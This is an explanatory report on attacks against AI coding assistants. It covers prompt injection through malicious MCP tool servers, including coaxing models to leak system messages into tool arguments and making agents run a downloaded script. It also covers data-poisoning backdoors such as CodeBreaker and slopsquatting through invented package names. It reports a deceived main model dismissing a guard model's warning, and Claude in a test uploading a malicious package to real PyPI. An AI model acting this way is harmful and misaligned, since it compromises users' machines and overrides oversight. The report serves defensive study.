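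To prepare the attack, the researchers used their own copies of the agents and added a tool that took the agent's system message as an argument. Models that refused to reveal this message in conversation often copied it into the argument, apparently because supplying an argument didn't resemble a forbidden request. This method recovered more of the hidden text than any other in 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model. The researchers learned the exact name of the agent's command tool this way and adapted the main attack to match.

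In the main attack, the user had connected the malicious server and asked the agent to write a maze game. The tool's description falsely presented it as a necessary setup step, so the agent called it first. The tool's result then contained an instruction to complete the setup by running a command that would download and execute a script. When the researchers put the same content into the description alone, the attack usually failed. They suggest that models treat descriptions as documentation but use results to decide what to do next.

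Xie and colleagues tried each combination up to ten times. For each agent, the table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the models they tested with it.

| Agent | Older release, older models | Newer release, older models | Newer release, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 20–100% | 30–100% | 0–100% |
| Cursor | 40–100% | 10–20% | 0–30% |
| Windsurf | 50–100% | 50–100% | 0–100% |
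| Trae | 20–80% | Not tested | 0–100% |
| Claude Code | 60–70% | 0% | 0% |
| Copilot | 20–100% | Not tested | Not tested |

The middle column separates the software's effect from the model's. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded in all ten attempts on the older version of Cursor and in two on the newer one. With the same model on Claude Code, the success rate dropped from 70% to zero. Xie and colleagues attribute both drops to a change in how the agents present tools. The model now sees only the tools' names at first, so the misleading description doesn't reach it.

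They conclude that this redesign is the decisive defence and that better model training helps but is not enough. However, their results suggest that training matters more than they conclude. On the newer Cline, which had no such redesign, the attack succeeded every time with Sonnet 4.5 and never with its successor, Sonnet 4.6. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a newer model, it succeeded every time on Cline, Windsurf and Trae, but only 30% of the time on Cursor. The redesigned software is still safer for users who can choose any model.

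Ten attempts are also too few to establish that an agent is safe. If the attack's true success rate were 26%, all ten attempts would still fail about one time in twenty. The redesign may also leave the agent vulnerable when the user asks for something that the malicious tool really does, because the agent would then have a good reason to call the tool and would read its result.

The older release of Claude Code already had a guard model that inspected commands. In one case that Xie and colleagues describe, the guard saw only the command, not the cover story, and correctly flagged it as an injection. But the guard could only warn the main model, which had been deceived by the cover story. The main model dismissed the warning as a false alarm and ran the command.

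Two scanners that examine tools for suspicious patterns flagged the attack on all six agents, but the researchers hadn't tried to hide it from them. Some agents also limited which commands could run or asked the user to approve risky ones.

The attack depends on the victim connecting to a hostile server. Xie and colleagues cite a survey by Li and Gao of 67,057 servers in six public registries, which found that submissions received minimal security checks. An attacker could have taken over as maintainer of 212 of the servers, which would also expose people who had chosen an honest server.

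### What the July 2026 revision changed

On 28 July 2026 the maintainers of MCP released a major revision of the standard. Its changes to authorisation concern remote servers. To use a remote server, a person typically signs in to a separate authorisation server, which issues a token that the client sends to the MCP server with every request.

A client may use several authorisation servers, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over a sign-in code from an honest one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to record which server it expects a response from before it sends the user to sign in. If the response names its issuer, the client must compare that name with its record and stop if they differ. Authorisation servers *should* include the name but don't yet have to. If a server omits it and hasn't advertised support for it, the client may proceed without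 the check.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also forbids a client to reuse its credentials with a different authorisation server. It phases out automatic client registration with each authorisation server. Instead, a client identifies itself by a web address where it publishes its details. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, each authorisation server can decide whether to restrict which domains it trusts.

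One of the most useful rules, an older one, is that a token must name the MCP server it is for and that server must reject tokens meant for any other. This prevents a stolen token from giving access to every service a person uses. WorkOS (2026) dates the client's part of this rule to June 2025 and notes that developers still widely omit both parts.

Authorisation as a whole remains optional. Local servers that the host starts directly should take their credentials from the user's machine instead of using this scheme. Even full compliance wouldn't have stopped the postmark-mcp theft, because these checks establish who is calling and which server a token is for, but not whether the server's code is malicious. Users had also given postmark-mcp permission to send email.

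### The dispute over handles

The revision also removed sessions from the protocol. Previously, a server could recognise a series of requests by a session identifier sent outside the conversation. Now, a server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a shopping basket, gives the model a short string called a handle, and the model includes it as an argument in later calls. The maintainers argue on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that this works better because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools.

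Critics object to this visibility. Backslash Security warned before the release that anyone who obtained the string could gain access. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that an attacker could obtain a handle through hostile text in a work ticket, without touching the server, and calls such a handle a valid credential.

The Model Context Protocol page on tools describes a handle on an authenticated server as "a name, not a capability", and advises the server to check the caller's authorisation on every call. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* is stricter and forbids servers to accept possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing each handle with the user's identity from the verified token. A thief then couldn't use a stolen basket number, just as customer A couldn't use customer B's order number.

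Kale's warning applies to servers that skip this check and to servers without any sign-in, where a caller needs only the string. The specification advises making handles hard to guess and letting them expire, but neither precaution helps against someone who has just read one in a conversation. Linking a handle to its owner also doesn't stop an agent hijacked by prompt injection from misusing it while acting for the owner, just as a session check didn't help against the hostile support ticket.

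Akamai, in a more balanced assessment, says the revision eliminates protocol session hijacking but leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves. Some developers probably won't build them. Kale cites an April 2026 scan that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet, though that number doesn't show how many didn't require a sign-in.

The specification relies largely on the host and the user to guard against poisoned descriptions. A person *should* be able to refuse any tool call, and the client *should* display the arguments before sending them. A careful user might then notice a private key in a weather request. The same display would have shown postmark-mcp users only the intended recipient, subject and text, because the server added the extra recipient after receiving the call.

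## CodeBreaker: completion models trained to suggest vulnerable code

A malicious tool server misleads a model while it runs, but an attacker can also tamper with the model's training examples, which is called data poisoning. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used data poisoning to plant a backdoor in a completion model. Their attack, CodeBreaker, trains the model to suggest vulnerable code when a chosen cue, the trigger, appears in the developer's file. Without the trigger, the model mostly completes code as well as before.

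### From a poisoned file to a break-in

Companies often fine-tune an existing code model, which means training it further on code for the kind of work they do. They collect much of that code from public repositories. An attack through this route has five stages, and each has its own conditions:

1. Poisoned files enter the training data. The attacker has to publish them where someone will collect them, and they have to survive any cleaning of the data.
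2. The model learns to link the trigger to the flaw. This takes enough poisoned files, and later training mustn't erase the link. The victim's own code must also contain the trigger.
3. A developer accepts the suggestion, so it has to fit the surrounding code and run.
4. The flaw ships. Tests, scanners and reviewers all have to miss it.
5. The attacker finds the finished program and exploits the flaw.

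The first stage can be cheap. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) cites estimates that a GitHub star, a mark of a project's popularity, costs about $2 to buy and that dataset collectors may take a repository once it has 600 stars. Buying that many would cost roughly $1,200, and some large public datasets don't require any stars.

The trigger is harder to choose, because the victim must supply it unknowingly. Rubel and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology suggest that an attacker would pick something already common in the target's files, such as a company's licence notice. The trigger then determines who receives the vulnerable suggestions.

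The papers on poisoning say little about the last stage, but it is a real obstacle. Nobody tells the attacker that a developer has accepted the flaw, and most flaws need something more before they are useful. CodeBreaker's three main test cases show what that might be:

- Cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays a user's text without neutralising any code in it. The attacker must get text onto a page that other people open, and can then run a script in their browsers.
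- Disabled certificate checks, so that a program no longer verifies which server it is talking to. The attacker must be able to intercept the connection.
- A server that listens on every network interface, including ones that face outwards. A firewall may still block the attacker, and the server may still ask for a password.

The attack success rates in this literature describe only the second stage, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half the affected companies would suffer a break-in. A backdoored model that makes tool calls could skip the third stage, since no developer has to accept its output.

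### Hiding the poison, 2021 to 2024

In 2021 Schuster and colleagues showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that poisoned files could make two completion models, GPT-2 and Pythia, recommend insecure code. One example was a weak encryption mode that lets patterns in the original data show through. In their targeted attacks, they looked for features that identified one project's files, such as a copyright notice, and trained the model to give the insecure suggestion only in those files.

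The vulnerable code was visible in their training files, which made it easy to remove. A static analysis tool, which searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it, could find the poisoned files before training began.

Aghakhani and colleagues answered this with *TrojanPuzzle*, first posted in 2023. They moved the insecure code into comments and documentation, which static analysis tools generally skip because the computer never executes them, but which a completion model still learns from. In the strongest version, they also replaced part of the flaw with a random word, so the complete flaw never appeared in the training data. The model learned to put a word from the developer's own file in that position.

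Yan and colleagues point out several weaknesses in this approach. Stripping comments from the training data also removes the poison. The developer's file has to contain the missing word, which may seldom happen. And the model suggests the flawed code in plain form, so a scanner on the developer's machine can catch it.

CodeBreaker addresses all of these by putting the flaw in executable code, which the researchers used GPT-4 to rewrite so that it looks different but does the same thing. The rewriting is meant to hide the flaw from whoever cleans the training data and, later, from whoever scans the model's suggestions.

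### What the CodeBreaker experiments measured

The main target was the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen-Multi, an open model from Salesforce. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 80,000 Python files from popular GitHub projects, 160 of which (0.2%) they had prepared themselves. Twenty of these contained the normal, secure code, and the other 140 were copies with the trigger and the flaw. Training on both kinds of file taught the model to behave differently depending on whether the trigger was present.

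For the test they took 40 other files, cut each one off just before the security-relevant code, and added the trigger. The model wrote ten suggestions for each file, or 400 in all. The attack success rate is then

attack success rate = insecure suggestions ÷ all suggestions made with the trigger present

When the cross-site scripting flaw was disguised to evade detection by GPT-4 and a comment served as the trigger, 185 of the model's 400 suggestions (about 46%) were insecure after one pass through the training data. Without the trigger, one in 400 was insecure.

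Some researchers instead count the share of files for which at least one suggestion is insecure, which here was 23 of 40, or 57.5%. This measure is always at least as high as the average and rises with the number of tries, so the two shouldn't be compared across papers. The average is closer to what a developer who sees one suggestion would experience.

The attack was also uneven across files. The 185 insecure suggestions came from at most 23 files, so where the backdoor worked, it produced the flaw in at least eight of the ten suggestions on average, and it produced none in the other files. Yan and colleagues ran each test at three settings of randomness and reported the highest result, so the figures somewhat favour the attacker.

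The next table gives the success rate for each flaw when the trigger is a comment, averaged over one, two and three passes through the training data.

| Planted flaw | No disguise | Disguised against static analysis | Disguised against GPT-4 | Disguised against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 39% | 37% | 39% | 26% |
| Disabled certificate checks | 39% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| Listening on every interface | 44% | 44% | 31% | 19% |

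Lightly disguising the vulnerable code barely reduced how often the model suggested it. Yan and colleagues designed the heaviest disguise after finding that ChatGPT's website sometimes detected vulnerabilities that the API missed. This disguise lowered the rate for all three flaws. It made the code longer, and the model often reproduced only part of it.

The backdoor was also less selective than the first example suggests. With the third flaw and the lightest disguise, the model gave the insecure suggestion 23% of the time without the trigger. A developer who tested the model on server code would have a fair chance of noticing this. General quality tests would not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models did as well as a cleanly trained one on a standard set of programming problems.

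### How disguise affected detection

Static analysis tools and GPT-4 caught the undisguised flaws every time. Yan and colleagues made 50 disguised versions of each of 15 flaws and ran them through five static analysis tools. They had used feedback from three of the tools to make the disguises, and those three missed every disguised version of the flaws they had rules for. Of the two tools not used for feedback, SonarCloud missed between 94% and 100% of the versions, depending on the flaw, and CodeQL missed between 62% and 100%. For the poisoning, the researchers used only versions that all five tools missed.

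Vulnerable code had to be disguised more heavily to get past GPT-4. GPT-4 checked each of the 15 flaws ten times. It missed nine of them in all ten checks, and each of the other six in four to eight. The paper's main results count every disguised suggestion as undetected. This overstates the attack's success, since GPT-4 still detected the cross-site scripting flaw in two of ten checks.

Disguises designed to evade GPT-4 also worked on models the researchers hadn't used. Of 30 disguised flaws, Llama 3 missed 29 and Gemini Advanced missed 25. Flagging all code that uses the same programming techniques would help little, because the techniques also have ordinary uses. GPT-4 wrongly flagged all 20 harmless examples of one technique and 13 of 20 harmless examples of another.

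All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Their results are the part of the work most likely to be out of date, because language models have since become far better at reading code. The static analysis tools may continue to fail for longer, since they depend on hand-written rules.

### Ten programmers and a poisoned assistant

Yan and colleagues also tested whether people would accept the suggestions. They recruited ten programmers with an average of 5.7 years' experience, six of whom had worked or studied in security, and didn't tell them what the study was about. Each participant used a poisoned model to build a web page that displayed product categories, and then a clean model to build a small chat server.

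Nine of the ten participants accepted at least one of the two planted flaws unchanged. The tenth, who disliked AI-written code, edited the suggestion but left a flaw in place. Elsewhere the paper reports eight acceptances for the poisoned model and seven for the clean one, with no significant difference.

Ten people are too few to show that no difference exists. The two models also came with different tasks, so comparing acceptance rates can't separate the effect of the code from that of the task. The study does show that experienced programmers, some with security training, can accept a disguised flaw when they are focused on making a program work. It took place in a laboratory without a second reviewer or an automated test, so it doesn't measure how many flaws would reach customers.

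### Some flaws are hard to teach

The success of these attacks varied more in the KIT study. Rubel and colleagues extended TrojanPuzzle so that the trigger and the flaw no longer need to share a word, which in principle lets any trigger produce any flaw. They poisoned 2% of the training data, ten times CodeBreaker's share, and used CodeGen models of three sizes. The table shows the share of suggestions that contained the flaw when the trigger was present, with the same model's share without the trigger in brackets.

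| Flaw | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder) | 64% (7%) | 77% (7%) | 73% (6%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 57% (5%) | 69% (9%) | 13% (12%) |
| Unsafe loading of data files | 41% (5%) | 14% (3%) | 12% (1%) |
| Disabled certificate checks | 17% (5%) | 15% (4%) | 22% (11%) |
| Weak password hashing | 1% (1%) | 1% (1%) | 0% (1%) |
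| Cross-site scripting | 1% (1%) | 1% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The largest model suggested the weak encryption mode 13% of the time with the trigger and 12% without it, so the trigger had almost no effect.

The attack failed completely here with cross-site scripting, CodeBreaker's leading example. Rubel and colleagues attribute this to the flaw's form, which uses rare code for a common task. The two attacks hide the flaw in different ways, so this failure doesn't contradict the CodeBreaker result, but it shows that success with one flaw and one method is weak evidence that an attack will work with others.

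They also ran a version closer to the original TrojanPuzzle with smaller shares of poisoned data. At 0.2%, the share CodeBreaker used, the path traversal flaw appeared in 13% of suggestions with the trigger and 12% without it. At 1%, it appeared in 64% of suggestions with the trigger. They failed to plant a database injection flaw at any share they tried.

### How many poisoned files an attacker needs

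Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If success depended on that share, large models would be fairly safe, because attackers would have to poison an enormous amount of data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

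Souly and colleagues planted documents in training data that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than the amount of clean data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

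Producing gibberish is much simpler than writing a working, vulnerable function in the right place. Souly and colleagues leave open whether harder behaviour needs more examples. They also didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

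The CodeBreaker results only partly fit the constant-number rule. Yan and colleagues doubled the training set to 160,000 files but kept the same 160 poisoned ones. After three training passes, the average success rate fell from 33% to 16% for the two lighter disguises but stayed at 24% for the heaviest.

Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

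They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the data don't show which one goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, and the effect then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

The result also holds for harmful habits. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on examples of cheating on a task, each with a system message that asked the model to cheat. When they mixed in clean examples, the share of broadly misaligned answers under that message rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

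Clarke and colleagues didn't test vulnerable code, but a CodeBreaker experiment suggests when clean data might help an attacker and when it would hinder one. Yan and colleagues tried an ordinary import line (a line that loads a library) as the trigger for code that disables certificate checks. With the lightest disguise, the attack succeeded about 5% of the time, against 35% when the trigger was a comment. They think this is because more than 700 clean files in the training set contained the same line next to secure code, which taught the model to associate the line with secure code. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the clean data never contained the trigger. Whether clean files contain the trigger may therefore matter more than how many there are, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate fell after Yan and colleagues doubled their training set.

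### From small models to today's assistants

The model attacked in CodeBreaker was very small even by 2024 standards. Yan and colleagues repeated the cross-site scripting attack on a larger version, with 2.7 billion parameters, and concluded that it worked about as well or slightly better. That is roughly true of the share of files with at least one insecure suggestion. The average rate of insecure suggestions is a better measure, and after three passes it was lower on the larger model for the lightest disguise (20.5%, against 31% on the smaller one) and for the disguise made against GPT-4 (24%, against 35%). For the heaviest disguise it was slightly higher (26%, against 24%). The KIT results also show no steady trend as the models grow.

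Much larger models can hold such a backdoor. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, planted backdoors in open models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, using the formatting style of the developer's code as the trigger. Many projects enforce one style automatically, so the trigger appears without anyone typing an unusual word. The backdoored 32-billion-parameter model produced code that failed to check its input in up to 95% of cases, and its performance on standard programming tests fell by less than 6%.

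But Tran and colleagues gave their attacker far more control. The attacker fine-tunes the model on more than 13,000 prepared samples for each type of flaw, publishes it, and waits for developers to download it. This is a serious risk for anyone who installs a model from an unknown publisher. The experiment doesn't show that a few hundred files on GitHub could do the same to a large company's assistant, because the company cleans its own data and puts the model through several further stages of training. *AKRASIA*, a 2026 paper, applies the same approach to newer code models that reason before they answer.

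Code models have gained much longer context windows since 2024, which probably helps attackers. The CodeGen models could take in only 2,048 tokens, so a licence notice at the top of a long file was often outside the context window by the time the model reached the vulnerable spot. Rubel and colleagues had to move their trigger closer to the flaw. With newer models, a trigger at the top of the file would still be within the context window.

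The mechanism very likely works on current assistants too, but the success rates varied too much with the flaw, the trigger and the model to predict the rate for a commercial product in late 2026.

### Changing suggestions without touching the training

An attacker who can't alter the training data may still be able to alter the code around the cursor. Greshake and colleagues tried this with a comment in 2023, and later researchers found more reliable methods.

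*XOXO* (2025) describes an attack that exploits how coding assistants gather code from elsewhere in a project. The assistant combines this code into one text without marking who wrote each part. A contributor can make edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged but lead the model to suggest insecure code in another file. A reviewer who checks what the edits do would find nothing wrong. Assistants also tend to run their models with little or no randomness, so an attack that works once will usually work again.

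*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (2024) presents INSEC, an attack that adds one short comment just above the cursor in every completion request. The attacker finds the comment beforehand by testing candidates and keeping those that most increase the rate of vulnerable code. This requires only query access to the model. The comment has little effect on ordinary completions, so the developer has no obvious reason to suspect an attack. But the attacker needs some way to alter the developer's requests.

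In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), the attacker gets that position through a compromised browser or user account. The paper argues that this is more practical than poisoning, because cleaning the data can remove the poison and a backdoor's behaviour is fixed after training. The second reason is stronger than the first. Rubel and colleagues tried to build a backdoor that let a later comment in the project choose the flaw, and they had to poison 10% of the data. Even then, it worked well only when the relevant words were within about five words of each other.

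An attacker who already controls a developer's browser or account could do many other things and may not need the model at all. The attack in *XOXO* is more worrying in this respect because the attacker contributes to a shared project, which strangers do every day.

### Defences at each stage

**Cleaning the training data.** In the KIT tests, static analysis found almost all of the undisguised poison, except for one flaw where detection depended on how the code gets its input. It found none of the planted flaws after Rubel and colleagues disguised them. Removing near-identical files didn't help much either. When the researchers used varied files instead of copies as poison, four of the six attacks still succeeded 46% to 64% of the time, though the other two weakened a good deal.

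Spectral signatures did better. The defender trains the model, examines its internal activations for every training file, discards the most unusual files and trains again. For all but one type of attack, discarding about 3% of the data removed 80% of the poison. Rubel and colleagues still count this among the defences that offer little protection. The remaining fifth matters because it would leave about 0.4% of the data poisoned, and in one of their tests 0.2% was enough to produce weak password hashing in 32% of suggestions. The same method did worse for Yan and colleagues, wrongly flagging 80% of the clean files. However, they tested it on only 40 files, and the clean ones were such close copies of the poisoned ones that they were extremely hard to tell apart.

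Clarke and colleagues raise another problem with testing datasets one at a time. A company could train a trial model on a suspicious dataset, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor when it mixes that dataset with clean data, so the trial would have to use the full mixture.

To repair a poisoned model, fine-pruning switches off the parts least active on clean code and then trains the model further on clean code. In the KIT tests, this cut the path traversal attack from 66% to 12%, about the same as without the trigger, without harming the model's general ability. The password hashing attack fell from 68% to 11% but didn't disappear. Fine-pruning was the most effective defence that Rubel and colleagues tried, but it needs a large set of code that is certainly clean, and a company that had one could have used it to train the model from the start.

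Other researchers look for signs of poisoning after training. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes a way to do this without access to the model's internals. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces a bad suggestion back to the training files responsible, which could help a company remove those files after an incident.

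Scanning the model's suggestions for flaws works against some attacks that get past data cleaning. The KIT attack hides the flaw only in the training files, and the model then suggests it in plain form, where a scanner with the right rule can find it. CodeBreaker disguises the flaw in both the training files and the suggestions. A defender could ask a language model whether the code looks deliberately obscured. Yan and colleagues call this promising, but they didn't test it, on the grounds that users wouldn't know to ask. That assumption was reasonable in 2024 but is weak for a company that has read their paper.

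The results from the ten programmers show that a quick look before accepting a suggestion isn't enough. A reviewer who works separately from the author has a better chance of catching the flaw, especially since disguised code is often strange for such a simple job. Testing the program's behaviour is more reliable still, because the disguise changes how the flaw looks but must preserve its effect. If a test connects the program to a server with an invalid certificate and the program accepts the certificate, the flaw is there, however the code is written. Similarly, a scan of the company's network from outside will find a server that accepts outside connections when it shouldn't.

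## Software packages that assistants invent or install on trust

A coding assistant can recommend something dangerous even if nobody has poisoned its training data. Most programs depend on packages, which are ready-made code that other people have published, and assistants suggest packages along with the code they write. Sometimes the suggested package doesn't exist. An attacker can then publish a package under that name and run code on the machine of anyone who installs it.

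### From an invented name to access

A developer adds a package by giving its name to a package manager, which downloads the package from a registry and installs it. The main public registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone with an email address can publish on them for free, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.

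An attacker can ask a model thousands of ordinary programming questions and check which packages in its answers are missing from the registry. The attacker then registers one of the missing names and uploads malicious code under it. When a developer later asks a similar question, the model may suggest the same name, and the package manager will install the attacker's package.

Packages can include scripts that run automatically during installation. Such a script has the permissions of whoever started the installation, so on a developer's machine it could copy source code or saved keys that give access to a company's servers. A package without an install script can do the same when the developer's program first loads it. The attacker doesn't need to contact the developer or tamper with the model.

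Security researchers call this slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. It is a variant of typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular package names to catch people who mistype them.

### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) is the standard measurement of how often models invent packages. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether each package the models named existed. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

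The attack depends on models inventing the same package name more than once. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In those runs, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. However, according to Churilov, 81% of the 205,474 different names that Spracklen's team collected were each produced by only one model.

Those models came out between mid-2023 and mid-2024, so the rates are out of date. In April 2026 Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models, and in November checked the names against the live registries. The first three columns of figures give the share of package mentions that were invented. The last column gives the share of all responses with at least one invented name.

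| Model | All packages | Python | JavaScript | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek's open model does about as well as the commercial ones, so the gap between leading open and commercial models has closed. But the best rate is practically the same as the 3.59% of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the older study. GPT-5.4-mini looks best in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

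All five models invented 104 of the same package names. These make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering a few of them. The registries block some of these names, but PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of the list open to registration.

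Small models that people run on their own computers still invent packages much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with under two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval-augmented generation cut the rate to 11.5%.

Churilov didn't test agents that can look up packages. Such an agent would probably discard many invented names by itself, but only until somebody registers them, because the lookup then succeeds.

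### Agents that followed vendors' documentation

Documentation can also name packages that nobody has registered. Many websites now publish an llms.txt file, a short guide to the site for AI agents. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. Software vendors use them for setup instructions, including commands that install packages.

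Researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, tested what happens when such a command names an unregistered package. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that they scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 files of this kind, of which 120, each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or web domain that nobody owned. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* puts the number of files at 8,565. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists ordinary causes for the unowned names, such as renamed projects and copying errors, as well as documentation that a model had partly made up.

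The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. Tom's Hardware reports that the first contact came after four minutes. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more contacts followed from other Fortune 500 companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

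The experiment shows that agents inside large companies installed software from strangers because a vendor's documentation named it. The published reports omit the exact number of companies and the number of agents that read the same instructions and declined, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They also omit whether a person approved each installation and what the agent's account could access. An agent in an isolated test environment with internet access would have sent the same message as one on an administrator's laptop.

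No prompt injection took place either. The vendors had written the commands in good faith, so a filter for hostile instructions would have found nothing. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, told an interviewer that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth", and that the people supervising them do too.

### Has anyone used this maliciously?

Malware has appeared under package names that models invent, but there is little public evidence of victims. Churilov found that outsiders had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. One of the new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the other 22. The person who uploaded the malware may have chosen the name for a reason unrelated to language models, and nothing shows that anyone installed it on a model's advice.

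The models suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the test. They may have learned these names from packages that once existed. The names are still attractive to an attacker wherever the registry lets someone claim them again.

Churilov also accidentally published the list of shared names, which stayed public for six months. Outsiders registered about 1% of them, the same share as for names that had never been public. The comparison was so small that it could only have detected a large increase, but it suggests that attackers weren't rushing to claim every invented name they could find.

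A more suggestive case involves documentation. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pandex researchers found one unclaimed name that somebody had already used for real malware. A reader commenting on Schneier's post quotes the researchers' description of an install command in the instruction file of Clerk, a company that makes sign-in software. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), a database entry from July, describes a malicious package that imitated Clerk's tools and, during installation, sent the user's name, the machine's name and the current folder to an outside server.

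This may be the case the researchers found. OSV classes the package as a reconnaissance probe and doesn't identify who uploaded it. A security researcher testing the same weakness might upload something similar, so the entry confirms that the package's behaviour was hostile but not that it was part of a criminal attack.

In the clearest account of damage, the attacker was an AI. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes a cybersecurity test by Anthropic in which Claude found a document telling developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. Claude created an email address and a PyPI account, then uploaded a malicious package under that name to the real registry. It was available for about an hour, and 15 systems outside the test downloaded it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to analyse them.

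### When the agent does the installing

An install command for an unregistered package name fails whether a developer or an agent runs it. Once an attacker registers the name, the command succeeds for both. This weakens the main distinction Heaton (2026) draws between them in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, that a developer who meets a missing package sees an error and looks for the right one, whereas an agent just runs the command.

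A coding agent can install a package before the developer has a chance to check it. With code completion, a developer who sees an unfamiliar package in a suggestion has to install it separately and can look it up first. An agent can write the code, run it, find that a package is missing, install it and run the program again, all within one task. The developer may see only that the program now works, after any install script has already run.

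An agent that repairs errors this way can also install the wrong package when the code is correct. In Python, the name a program uses to load a package may differ from the package's name in the registry. The image library Pillow, for example, loads as PIL. Churilov excluded such cases from the count because the code was right. But an agent that sees the load name in an error message and tries to install a package by that name would still get whatever the registry holds under it.

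Agents also install a lot of software. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports figures from Bloom Security, a company with a commercial interest in the problem. In Bloom's sample of large companies, agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and nearly 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. The article also gives two or three direct installations a day for developer machines, which is under 100 a month, so the higher figure may be for machines running several agents.

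Heaton recommends requiring a person's approval before any installation and calls this the only control that closes the route. It would have interrupted the installations in the Pandex experiment, unless someone was already approving them. At 350 requests a month, though, a developer would get more than ten a day and might soon approve them by habit. The request would also seem consistent with the vendor's own documentation.

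### Controls on dependencies

Checking that a package exists is the easiest precaution, but it gives little protection because an attacker's package would also pass. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run locally and flagged 179 of the 823 package names they produced. Only half of those were missing from PyPI, while the other half existed but had suspicious details, which doesn't prove they were malicious. A reviewer can learn more from a package's age, release history and number of users.

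A lock file lists the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a cryptographic fingerprint of each, so that the next installation gets the same files. Heaton suggests that it also stops an agent from quietly adding a package, but this requires the package manager to run in a strict mode that refuses anything not already listed, and the agent must not be able to change the mode or the list. An ordinary install command adds the new package to the lock file and runs its scripts. A reviewer may notice the extra entry, but only after the code has run on the developer's machine.

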